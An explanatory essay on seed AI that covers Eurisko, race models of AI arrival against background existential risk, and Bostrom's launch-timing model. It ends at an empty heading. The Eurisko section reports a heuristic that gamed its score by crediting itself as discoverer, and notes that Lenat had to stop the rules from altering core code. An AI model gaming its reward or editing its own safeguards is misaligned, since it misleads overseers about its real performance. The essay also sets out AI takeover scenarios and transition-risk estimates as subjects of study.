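# How hard is seed AI, and would it arrive before humanity destroys itself?

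## What seed AI is and why its difficulty is said to matter

Seed AI is an artificial intelligence that can improve its own design and then use each improvement to make the next. It can start out less clever than a person, as long as it can do some useful work on itself. Each slightly better version could then do better work, and the process might carry it up to human ability and beyond. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, coined the term in the late 1990s.

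One argument from about the same time is that the difficulty of seed AI matters for human survival, because seed AI has to arrive before some other technology destroys humanity. If seed AI is easy, companies and governments will build it in time without any special push. If it is very hard, they may lose patience and stop, and another disaster may come first. A rival view is that AI is itself the greater danger, so it would be better if seed AI were hard to build.

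Yudkowsky's definition of seed AI widened over about three years. In a November 1999 mailing-list exchange, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed the term as his own and defined it narrowly as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999), a plan to build AI before nanotechnology could wipe humanity out, described a program "initially dumber than human, but capable of redesigning itself to increase intelligence", and then of using the added intelligence to redesign itself again. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) settled on an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

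Recursive self-improvement is the feedback loop in which AI does work that makes better AI. Human knowledge also builds on itself, growing faster the more of it there is, but it isn't recursive in this sense because the brains doing the learning have stayed much the same for tens of thousands of years. Yudkowsky called processes like this weakly self-improving, and kept "strongly self-improving" for a process whose products make the improver itself smarter. He also warned that a seed AI would start out feeble, so human programmers would do nearly all the useful work at first, and that self-improvement is "not a cheap way to achieve AI".

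The underlying idea dates back at least to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, described a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good's machine starts above the human level, but a seed AI may start well below it, so the idea of seed AI seemed to bring the explosion closer.

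### Eurisko

Yudkowsky thought the best existing example of a seed AI was Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed at Stanford from 1976 onwards. Lenat's previous program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics by making small changes to short pieces of code and checking whether the results looked interesting. It worked well for a while, then stopped making progress because it could not come up with new heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided what it tried next. With Eurisko, Lenat tried to build a program that could create its own heuristics.

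Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored its heuristics in the same format as everything else it knew about. A number, a spaceship's gun and a rule for generalising concepts were all records with named slots, and a rule that could alter one record could alter any other, including another rule. In one run, Eurisko applied a heuristic for generalising whatever had often succeeded. It took a successful rule and replaced an "and" in the rule's conditions with an "or". The looser rule's conditions were met much more often, but it was useful no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have blocked the mistake. After a trial period, it kept one of them and a variant of another. The program thus completed the full loop on a very small scale, changing a method, measuring the result and then changing how it changes methods.

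Eurisko's best-known success came in a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which players each spend a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the rulebooks. Over about 1,300 hours of computer time, Eurisko designed fleets, fought simulated battles between them and drew design rules from the winners. Most human entrants brought about 20 large ships with enormous guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and it won the 1981 national tournament although nobody on the project had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a quite different fleet. Lenat had gone through the output about every twelve hours, throwing out bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He credited himself with about 60 percent of the win and the program with 40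 percent, and thought that neither could have won alone.

Lenat made Eurisko's control procedure editable so that the program could improve it, but its attempts "always resulted in bugs". In mathematics, 500 hours of running produced a thousand candidate concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristics specific to mathematics. One heuristic reached almost the top score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a promising conjecture appeared, and Lenat had to stop the rules from changing a small core of code.

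Attempts to improve heuristics had failed for years because each heuristic held about a page of code, and almost any blind change to a page of code breaks it. Lenat's group split the heuristics into many small slots, which cut the average piece from 60 lines to 3, and the same blind changes then began to produce good rules. Eurisko later invented some slots of its own, but people made the change that allowed it to improve. Eurisko seems to belong to a middle stage in the series Yudkowsky described, where the program finds many minor improvements but only its programmers' work is strong enough to "open up new volumes of the design space". At the next stage, the program's own improvements sometimes do that too.

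It is hard to know whether the program could have gone further. Yudkowsky complained that later AI programs reused almost nothing of its design, and guessed that this was partly because its source code was closed. According to the LessWrong wiki editors Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox, the code was not public until Lenat's death in 2023. One unrepeated project is weak evidence either way.

### From one program to an industry

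In the older picture, seed AI is a single program that edits itself. *Seed AI*, a 2020 Alignment Forum wiki entry by prhodes, Swimmer963 and colleagues, still defines it as a general intelligence that rewrites its own source code "without human intervention".

Today's leading AI systems improve differently, because their abilities sit mostly in billions of numbers set by training and very little in code that a program could rewrite. Making a better system means gathering data, testing ideas in small experiments, writing training software and then running a data centre for weeks or months to train a successor. AI systems now do part of that work alongside people, and each successor can do more of it than the last. The improvement loop therefore includes AI systems, researchers and data centres, and "self-improvement" is a loose term for it, since one model helps to build another. Eurisko was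 already closer to this than to the wiki entry's lone program, because Lenat weeded out its bad output every morning.

This makes the starting point harder to locate. A feedback loop that includes people can speed up for years because companies keep hiring and buying chips. The threshold that matters for the race between seed AI and human self-destruction is self-sustaining improvement, meaning AI progress that keeps accelerating without more human researchers or computing power.

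### Three things "hard" can mean

The difficulty of seed AI, in the plain sense, is the total research effort needed to reach self-sustaining improvement. In 2002, nobody knew how much effort that would take. Yudkowsky said he had "no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is located", though he expected that a project would first need to achieve some kind of general intelligence.

A project could reach that point and still find the going hard, if each round of improvement yields too little to fuel the next. Yudkowsky compared this to a row of dominoes: the size of one domino matters less than whether its fall topples the next. A little arithmetic shows why. Suppose an improvement worth 1 unit makes possible further improvements worth *k* units, which make possible others worth *k*², and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total is

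1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*).

If *k* is 0.5, the chain of improvements doubles the original gain and then levels off. If *k* is 0.9, the chain multiplies the gain by ten. If *k* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and improvement continues until something outside the formula stops it. Eurisko's *k* was evidently below 1.

J. S. Hall made the related point that an AI equal to its human makers could presumably build another equal to itself, but it does not logically follow that either could improve without limit. Yampolskiy (2015), in a survey of self-improving software, also examined how limits on computation restrict self-improvement. Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), came to treat the return on reinvested intelligence as the key issue. The closest measurable quantity is the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times AI research efficiency doubles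 when cumulative research effort doubles.

The third factor is generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes. Thirty rounds take seven months if each lasts a week and thirty years if each lasts a year, even if the gain per round is identical. Eurisko could simulate a fleet battle in 2 to 30 minutes, but a loop that needs new chip factories would have to wait for them to be built. In a race between seed AI and human self-destruction, generation time matters as much as the other two factors, because a war or pandemic could come before the next training run.

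How hard seed AI is to start doesn't determine how fast it then improves. It might take enormous effort to start and then improve at a runaway pace within weeks, or take little effort to start and then improve slowly. An optimist who thinks the starting point is near and a sceptic who expects each round of improvement to yield less may therefore not disagree about anything yet.

### The race argument

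Laid out as premises, the argument runs as follows.

1. Technologies other than AI carry some chance of existential catastrophe every year, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. This yearly chance is the background risk, *h*. Testing the premise takes estimates of *h* for each hazard, and some reason to think the danger will last as long as the wait does. A short burst of danger would make for a different race.

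2. A working seed AI would end that danger, or shrink it to very little. Yudkowsky defined success as the existence of a greater-than-human mind "with enough power to prevent catastrophe". The evidence has to show that gains per round stay large enough to carry AI far past human ability, and also that such ability buys protection against, say, an engineered virus.

3. The date of arrival depends on the difficulty and on how much effort people put in each year. This is close to a truism, but it assumes that effort buys progress at a fairly steady rate. Data on what extra researchers and extra computing power achieve would test that, as would measurements of how much research AI already does.

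4. If seed AI is easy, ordinary markets and governments will supply enough effort to reach it before a catastrophe. Expert forecasts of arrival dates bear on this, and so do records of spending.

5. If seed AI is very hard, they will supply too little, or give up. Here the evidence has to come from how long investors and states have kept paying for research that was slow to deliver, and from whether half-finished AI earns money along the way.

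If all five hold, humanity's survival depends heavily on how hard seed AI is, a technical fact that nobody chose. Anyone hoping to improve the odds should then worry most about the case in which it is very hard.

This two-branch version is a reconstruction from scattered passages, most of them Yudkowsky's. He wrote that humanity was fast approaching the point where it must exceed its present intelligence to survive, which covers the first two premises. For the easy branch, he quoted with approval a rule he called Clemmensen's Law, that "the existing system suffices to permit technological advance to the singularity". The hard branch has much less support. In a note to the 2001 revision of his plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a small private team might now be enough to build seed AI, and that if the problem proved less tractable, the earlier scheme of creating an AI industry would still serve as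 a fallback. He thus planned to meet greater difficulty with a bigger effort, and did not predict that the world would give up.

Premise 5 is also the weakest part of the argument. If seed AI is harder to build, it takes longer at any given level of spending, and that delay alone increases the cumulative background risk. The premise adds that spending falls, which need not happen if every partial success is a product that customers want. The argument also leaves out the wide range of cases in which seed AI is hard enough to take decades but not hard enough to deter funders.

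The premises concern only whether seed AI arrives in time, not whether it is safe. Good saw this gap in 1965. He opened by writing that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine", a line reproduced by the online library organism.earth. He went on to call that machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell its makers how to control it. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge quotes this condition in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, but the organism.earth version of the sentence stops before it.

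The transition risk, *q*, is the chance that building seed AI itself causes an existential catastrophe. If *q* is small, an early arrival shortens humanity's exposure to other risks while adding little risk of its own. If *q* is large, humanity could be worse off if seed AI is easy than if it is hard. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from irreversible collapse and from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps in comfort, but lose any real influence over the future. A seed AI could remove the threat from every other technology, as premise 2 requires, and still leave humanity permanently disempowered.

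## How difficulty, effort and yearly risk combine: a worked calculation

If we ignore for now the chance that seed AI itself destroys humanity, whether it arrives in time depends on how many years it takes and how likely humanity is to survive that long.

Suppose the background risk *h* is the same every year. Humanity gets through one year with probability 1 − *h*, and through *T* years with that number multiplied by itself *T* times. For small *h* the result is almost exactly

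*P* = exp(−*hT*),

where exp is the exponential function and *P* is the chance that seed AI comes first.

The waiting time *T* depends on the difficulty, *D*, and on how much work people do. A convenient unit is one year of work at today's rate. Today's effort, *E*, is then 1 per year, and a difficulty of 100 means a century of work at the present pace. If effort grows at a steady rate *g*, the work of *T* years adds up to *E*(exp(*gT*) − 1)/*g*. Seed AI arrives when that total reaches *D*, so

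*T* = ln(1 + *gD*/*E*) / *g*,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

The inputs below are illustrative. Effort grows at 5% a year, and the yearly risk of catastrophe, *h*, is either 0.2% or 1%, which gives an 18% or 63% chance of catastrophe per century. Published estimates of the real risk differ widely.

| Difficulty *D* | Years to arrival, effort growing 5% a year | Chance AI comes first, *h* = 0.2% | Chance AI comes first, *h* = 1% | Years to arrival, flat effort |
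|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 93% | 70% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 124 | 78% | 29% | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 216 | 65% | 11% | 1,000,000 |

If effort grows over time, a problem ten thousand times as hard as the easiest case, the hardest considered, takes only six times as long. Effort that grows 5% a year doubles about every 14 years, so once the work is well under way, a problem twice as hard takes only about 14 years longer.

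Putting the two formulas together gives

*P* = (1 + *gD*/*E*)^(−*h*/*g*).

The exponent is the ratio of yearly risk to yearly growth in effort, and it determines how much difficulty matters. At *h* = 0.2% the ratio is 0.04, and making a hard problem ten times harder cuts the chance that seed AI arrives first by about 9%. At *h* = 1% the ratio is 0.2, and the same change cuts the chance by 37%. If risk and growth were both five times higher than in the first case, the cut would still be about 9%.

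### When effort stops growing

If effort stays constant, *T* is *D*/*E*. Seed AI with a difficulty of 10,000 then takes 10,000 years, and even at the lower risk, humanity's chance of surviving that long is about two in a billion. With a difficulty of 100, the chance of surviving until seed AI arrives is 82% at the lower risk and 37% at the higher.

However, steady growth in effort for centuries is a strong assumption. In the hardest case, yearly effort is 50,000 times today's level when seed AI arrives. If the world economy grew at 3% a year throughout, seed AI research would need a share of it 76 times as large as today's, which is impossible if today's share is above about 1.3%.

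If effort instead grows at 5% a year until it reaches 100 times today's level and then stays there, a difficulty of 10,000 takes 172 years rather than 124. A difficulty of 1,000,000 takes about 10,000 years rather than 216.

Shrinking effort is worse still. If effort falls by 5% a year, all future work adds up to 20 units, and no problem harder than that gets solved. Premise 5 of the race argument describes this situation, in which people lose patience, so the premise depends mostly on how people behave. Great difficulty would make seed AI arrive too late only if effort levels off or the yearly risk is high, and whether effort keeps growing depends on markets and governments.

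The benefit of extra effort also depends on whether it raises the starting level or the growth rate. With *D* = 10,000 again, doubling effort at the start, and so in every later year, brings arrival forward by about 14 years, from 124 to 110. Doubling the growth rate to 10% brings it forward by about 55 years, to 69. At *h* = 1%, the doubled start raises the chance of winning from 29% to 33%, and the doubled growth rate raises it to 50%. A one-off donation to a laboratory does neither, since it adds a fixed amount of work once and leaves effort in later years unchanged.

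### When nobody knows the difficulty

Nobody knows *D* to within a factor of ten, or perhaps a factor of a thousand. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a way to reason about such cases in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). His examples include an economical fusion reactor, the Goldbach conjecture and machine superintelligence. He defines difficulty as a threshold, so a problem is completely solved once *D* resources have gone into it, and not at all before. The race formula uses the same definition.

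His test for deep ignorance is that no range from *X* to 10*X* deserves more than a 30% chance of containing the answer. For beliefs as vague as that, he suggests a simple approximation. Choose the least effort that could plausibly be enough, *x*, and the most that could plausibly be necessary, *y*, and spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between them. The chance that a total effort *z* solves the problem is then

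ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

Suppose seed AI takes between 100 and 1,000,000 units of effort, with a 25% probability for each factor of ten. This distribution passes the test. Each doubling of total effort within the range adds 7.5 percentage points to the probability of success, whether from 200 to 400 units or from 200,000 to 400,000. Below 100 units there is no chance of success, and by 1,000,000 success is certain, so further effort adds nothing.

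In a follow-up on cost-effectiveness, Cotton-Barratt combined this with exponentially growing effort and found that the yearly chance of success is constant until effort reaches the top of the range. Later doublings take far more work, but the growing field completes them at regular intervals. Judged from today, seed AI in the example has no chance of arriving for 36 years, then a chance of roughly 0.55% in each year up to year 216.

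Averaged over the whole range of difficulties, the chance that AI comes first is 78% at the lower risk and 33% at the higher. Replacing the range with a single number can give a badly wrong answer. The average difficulty in this example is about 109,000 units, because the hardest cases dominate the average, and using it in the race formula at *h* = 1% gives only 18%. That figure is too low because it misses the easy cases, which supply much of the chance that AI comes first.

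Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Coefficient Giving, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, similarly treats the years of research on artificial general intelligence so far as a series of failed trials. In one version, each 1% increase in the total researcher-years to date counts as a trial, as Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains. A field whose total grows by 5% a year therefore gets about five trials a year, whatever its size.

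The even spread is only an approximation, and Cotton-Barratt describes two ways it can fail. A problem may require a large amount of routine work however clever the solution is, which rules out the lowest levels of effort. Or people may already know a slow method that is sure to work, so the probability is concentrated at the effort that method requires, with none above it. He also considers the Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit and which Fallenstein and Mennen had proposed for general-purpose AI. It gives nearly the same answer for the value of extra work, but it implies a real chance of success at any minute, which is hard to believe of a project that is visibly far from finished.

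A single threshold is a crude model of a research field, because researchers solve many problems along the way. In a piece on the theory of research returns, Cotton-Barratt argued that such fields also yield roughly equal gains per doubling of effort, provided the difficulties of their problems range over several orders of magnitude. In one of his toy examples, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and researchers work on all of them at once. They have solved 16 after 200 units of work, 58 after 1,000 and 81 after 2,000. But partial progress can mislead, because one remaining sub-problem may account for nearly all the difficulty.

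### Where extra effort makes a difference

Cotton-Barratt argues that a solvable research problem will probably be solved eventually, so extra work mostly brings the solution forward. If everyone else's effort stays the same, one extra unit of work brings it forward by 1/*R* years, where *R* is the yearly effort at the time of the solution. For *D* = 100, *R* is 6, so one extra unit today saves two months. It saves about 17 hours for *D* = 10,000 and about ten minutes for *D* = 1,000,000. A delay in ordinary research means losing the benefits of the years in between, but in the race it can mean losing everything if the catastrophe falls within that short period.

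Larger pushes show a different pattern. The next table gives the chance that AI comes first at *h* = 1%.

| Difficulty *D* | No extra effort | Starting effort doubled | Growth rate doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 100 | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| 10,000 | 29% | 33% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 11% | 13% | 32% |
| 1 trillion | under 1% | under 1% | 8% |

Doubling the starting effort or the rate at which effort grows achieves little when seed AI is about to arrive anyway. At a difficulty of one trillion, doubling the starting effort also achieves little, and doubling the growth rate helps only if effort goes on to grow a hundred-billion-fold. Both gains peak at intermediate difficulties, a little above 100 for the doubled starting effort and in the tens of thousands for the doubled growth rate.

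*Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026), a study by the research group Forethought of how far people can influence the long-term future, contains a more general model of this kind. In it, each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whatever the starting odds. The gain in probability is then α*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success without the effort and α measures the effort's leverage. The gain is greatest when *p* is 50%, and about a twenty-fifth as large when *p* is 1% or 99%.

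The value of effort also depends on whether a 50% estimate reflects an open outcome or ignorance of one that is nearly settled. Forethought compares a city council whose members are undecided about a bill with one that will follow a mayor who has already decided, though outsiders don't know which way. An outsider might give the bill a 50% chance in both cities, but lobbying is worth much more where the council is undecided. In the model, the expected gain is α[*m*(1 − *m*) − *v*], where *m* and *v* are the mean and variance of *p*. The gain is 0.25α if *p* is certainly 50%, but less than 0.05α if *p* is equally likely to be 5% or 95%.

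Seed AI could easily be like the city with the mayor. Someone may give it even odds of arriving in time because they believe it is either fairly easy or nearly impossible. Extra effort is then less likely to decide the outcome than the even odds suggest. Forethought cautions that α varies enormously between problems and can vary within one. For a fixed sum of money, α clearly varies within this problem, as the drop from two months to ten minutes shows.

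The date of the threatened catastrophe is uncertain too. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, studied work on a problem whose difficulty and deadline are both unknown. He wrote about AI safety research, with the arrival of AI as the deadline, but the reasoning also applies when the deadline is a catastrophe. An extra unit of work raises the chance of success by an amount proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is here the total work done before the deadline. At 5% growth, people would do about 224 units of work before a catastrophe in year 50 and about 36,000 before one in year 150. If both totals fall inside the plausible range of difficulty, the extra unit adds about 160 times as much to the chance of success when the catastrophe comes in year 50. Permanently raising total work by a given percentage, however, adds the same amount in both cases.

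### What the model leaves out

The assumption that the yearly risk *h* is constant is probably the least realistic part of the calculation. It implies that humanity will eventually destroy itself unless AI arrives, since even a small constant risk adds up without limit. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let the yearly risk change as technology advances, and replace *hT* with the sum of the risk over all the years. They argue that the risk may rise and then fall, because richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety.

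The result depends heavily on when the danger comes. If *h* is 1% for the next fifty years and 0.1% after that, the chances for the three difficulties in the first table become 70%, 56% and 51%, so it hardly matters whether seed AI is hard or very hard. If *h* is instead zero for fifty years and 1% from then on, the chances become 100%, 48% and 19%, and difficulty matters a great deal.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also find that when the danger depends only on the level of technology, speeding up all technology together tends to lower the total risk, or at worst leave it unchanged, because humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage. This finding doesn't apply to speeding up seed AI alone, because the dangerous technologies would arrive no sooner.

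The model also leaves out luck. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges this and expects luck to make little difference, but in a long race it could make a large one. Suppose that each year brings a 0.5% chance of an insight that completes seed AI at once, on top of the steady accumulation of work. At *h* = 1%, the chance of winning rises from 29% to 44% for a difficulty of 10,000, and from 11% to 36% for a difficulty of 1,000,000. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, drops the assumption that all effort counts equally towards a fixed total. His problem-solver has to think up approaches, some of which are no good, and can't tell whether a failure means a bad approach or a hard problem. The best strategy alternates between trying new approaches and going back to abandoned ones. On this view, a field pursuing a bad idea can work for decades without reducing the difficulty that remains.

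The formula also assumes that AI contributes nothing until it is finished. In practice, half-finished AI can do research, which adds to the effort people supply. If this help doubled the growth rate from year 50 onwards, a problem of difficulty 10,000 would take 94 years instead of 124, and one of difficulty 1,000,000 would take 140 instead of 216. The help saves more years on harder problems because more of the work remains when the help begins. If the growth rate kept rising, it would save even more.

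Finally, the formula leaves out *q*, the transition risk from seed AI itself. Including it makes humanity's chance of coming through safely (1 − *q*)*P*. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* combines background and transition risk similarly. A fixed *q* of 10% lowers every chance in the first table by a tenth, so an early arrival is still best. But *q* may fall over time if people work on safety. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) gives a very uncertain guess of 50% for a superintelligent AI built that year, falling by about one percentage point with each year of safety research. With those figures and *h* at 0.2%, humanity's chance is about 80% if seed AI takes 36 years and about 90% if it takes 50, so humanity would be better off if seed AI were somewhat harder to build.

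## The case for building AI before other technologies destroy humanity

Around 2000, the technology Yudkowsky feared most was nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom and can copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularised the idea in the 1980s, and the Texas company Zyvex was trying to build the first such machine, called an assembler.

Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading*, considered what would happen if Zyvex succeeded. He thought the American government would probably confiscate the technology. The government might then conquer the world or keep the technology secret, or the secret might leak and lead a rival to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He thought this would end in either dictatorship or "nanowar", a war fought with nanotechnology. He expected defences to come too late. He guessed that self-copying weapons would arrive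 three months after the first assembler, shields against accidental runaway copying after a year, and a lunar colony after two years. He expected that there would never be a shield against self-copying machines designed as weapons.

Yudkowsky thought AI could be just as destructive, except that "an AI can have a conscience". He also expected self-improving AI to go from below human ability to far above it so fast that nobody would have time to misuse it on the way. In *The next 100 months*, a mailing-list post from late 1999, a newborn superintelligence takes over a basement laboratory at ten in the morning and makes an assembler. By eleven, assemblers have spread unnoticed through the atmosphere, and by two in the afternoon the transition is complete. The AI builds the dangerous technology itself before anyone else can. Yudkowsky did wonder, though, whether any technology able to save the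 world could blow it up two years earlier.

### Comparing dates

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky estimated that at the "current rate, no Singularity", nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010, AI in about 2020 and uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) in about 2040. These dates assumed no special push for any technology and no help from the others on his list. AI was ten years behind nanotechnology but easy to speed up with money, so a determined effort might close the gap. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up, so he ruled it out. He set a target of 2010 for seed AI, and preferably 2005, because he thought a later date would probably be too late. He did not consider these the most likely dates.

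He thought that a couple of dozen people could probably build superhuman AI if they had unlimited time, but that a whole industry could do it faster. His proposed institute would write the core of an AI system and give it away, much as the inventors of the World Wide Web gave away its protocols. The first product would be a modest tool that helped programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply. By his figures, information technology made up half of American capital spending, so the savings would attract companies. Those companies would try out new ideas, and their computers would generate improvements for everyone to share.

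In the 2001 revision, Yudkowsky switched to a small private team because he thought he understood seed AI better. The team would build the AI in three stages and keep the code unpublished. In terms of the earlier calculation, the industry was a way to make effort grow faster. By switching to a private team, he was betting that the difficulty *D* was lower than he had supposed.

He also planned for nanotechnology coming first. One fallback was a survival station, probably in space, that could support life indefinitely and grow into a full society. People would have to build it before military nanotechnology existed and put it out of the weapons' reach. If anyone survived there, he reasoned, someone would eventually build AI. He wanted engineers to do as much of the design as possible in advance.

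Yudkowsky rated a "brute-force" seed AI as the most effective fallback. Programmers would design it in advance but couldn't run it until nanotechnology supplied vastly faster computers. It would make up for poor judgement by searching enormous numbers of possibilities, as the chess computer Deep Blue did when it beat Garry Kasparov. Yudkowsky expected such computers to be among the first products of nanotechnology, so the dangerous interval might be short. He didn't know whether sheer computing power could bring a program up to human intelligence, but thought human evolution made it worth trying.

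The prospect of nanotechnology might also set off a nuclear war. Yudkowsky expected humanity to survive such a war, lose ten to fifty years, and then face the same race again. He therefore proposed storing AI research somewhere that would survive it.

### The order of arrival

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned this into a general argument about the order in which technologies arrive. In a 2002 paper on existential risks, he proposed "differential technological development", slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he applied the idea to superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. He argued that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will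 have to face its risks anyway. But a superintelligence could protect humanity from nanotechnology, which offers no comparable protection from superintelligence.

Let *n* be the chance that nanotechnology destroys humanity if it arrives first, and *q* the transition risk from AI, as before. If AI comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, humanity survives with probability 1 − *q*. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity has to survive both, which has probability (1 − *n*)(1 − *q*). With *n* at 20% and *q* at 30%, humanity's chance of survival is 70% if AI comes first and 56% if nanotechnology does, even though AI is the more dangerous technology in this example.

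This assumes that *q* is the same in both cases. If nanotechnology comes first and the extra years of safety work cut *q* to 10%, humanity's chance of survival becomes 72%, slightly better than with AI first. The two chances are equal if *q* falls to 12.5%. Bostrom's advice in 2003 was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", but great care may delay it.

By the time of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom was distinguishing state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as humanity remains in some condition, so it adds up over time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from a change, such as the arrival of a new technology, and its size need not depend on how long the change takes. In the race formula, *h* is a state risk and *q* is a step risk.

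Nanotechnology as Yudkowsky imagined it is also a step risk: it poses no danger until it arrives, then causes a crisis. Each year sooner that AI arrives slightly reduces the danger from asteroids, but it reduces the danger from nanotechnology only if it changes which technology comes first. If nanotechnology is due in 2060, moving AI from 2040 to 2035 gives no extra protection against it. The EA Forum entry suggests that most existential risk comes from step risks, because natural risks are mostly state risks and the larger, human-made risks are mostly step risks. Nuclear weapons are an exception, since the danger lasts as long as the arsenals do.

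In the 2014 book, Bostrom still expected superintelligence to virtually eliminate natural risks. But he judged the state risks of waiting to be low compared with the step risk of AI, so he thought faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad because it would bring AI sooner. *Superintelligence 27*, notes for an online reading group on the book, includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter". Astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so at least one step between a star's formation and a space-faring civilisation must be extremely hard to pass. If that step lies in humanity's future, something probably destroys civilisations like ours. AI is a poor candidate, because a rogue AI that colonised space would be as visible as a civilisation that did. The danger then more likely comes before AI, perhaps from something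 nobody has thought of.

One commenter replied that an AI could wipe out its makers without going on to colonise space. Another thought that, even combined, the known risks were not nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, and took this as a sign that the hard step was already behind us. The origin of life could be that step. Amodei's argument is a reason to take unknown dangers seriously, but it does not include an estimate of *h* for the coming century.

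### Bostrom's 2026 timing model

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) made a new case for building superintelligence quickly, based mainly on the deaths of people now alive. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejected the common comparison with Russian roulette.

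He assumed that the average person has 40 years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, medicine gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. When the only choice is between launching now and never launching, a launch with a chance *x* of disaster raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

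which holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

If waiting makes AI safer, the best time to launch is when another year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than another year of ordinary deaths would cost. Suppose that safety work reduces the risk at a steady continuous rate *s*. Bostrom's assumptions then imply that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

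(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*),

where *m*₀ is today's yearly death rate, 1/40, and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The waiting times below are Bostrom's, and the second column comes from the formula.

| Yearly cut in AI risk | Launch once risk is at or below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% | Wait if risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years |
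| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

If safety work makes little headway, the best choice on these assumptions is to accept a 69% chance of killing everyone, because people would otherwise die of old age while they waited. The result is sensitive to how much people value the distant future. When the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, discounting future years of life at 3% a year lengthens the best wait from zero to 29 years. Bostrom also considered cases where life after superintelligence is twice as good, which favours an earlier launch, and where each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, which favours a later one.

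In a more detailed version, Bostrom assumes that safety work goes fastest just after AI is ready, because researchers can then study the real system. The risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, then 25% a year for another year, and more slowly after that. If AI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause before launch is about nine months. If people could skip the five years, it would be better to skip them and launch after 1.3 years of work on the finished system. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But much of the case for hurrying and then pausing depends on the burst of safety progress, which is an assumption.

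The model counts only the interests of people alive today. Several readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that living people also care whether humanity survives. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. He also wrote, in the paper's discussion on LessWrong, that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

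The best time to launch AI depends heavily on whose interests count. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the background risk *h* replaces the yearly death rate in the formula, and the best time to launch is when the risk from AI has fallen to *h*/(*h* + *s*), assuming successful AI ends the background risk. Suppose again that safety work cuts the risk from AI by 10% a year from a starting point of 20%. With *h* at 1%, people should wait about 8 years, until the risk is 8.7%. With *h* at 0.2%, they should wait about 23 years, until it is 1.9%. Bostrom's figure for people alive today was 8 months, so most of the urgency in his model comes from ageing and ordinary disease, and much less from the threat of human extinction. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* likewise finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that people who care only about their own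 survival should accept a higher risk.

Even for people alive today, the case for hurrying would weaken if medicine slowed ageing without superintelligence. Bostrom gives the example of a foreseeable 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline. People would then be less likely to die during a 50-year wait for safer AI than they now are during a 10-year wait.

### When the deadline passes

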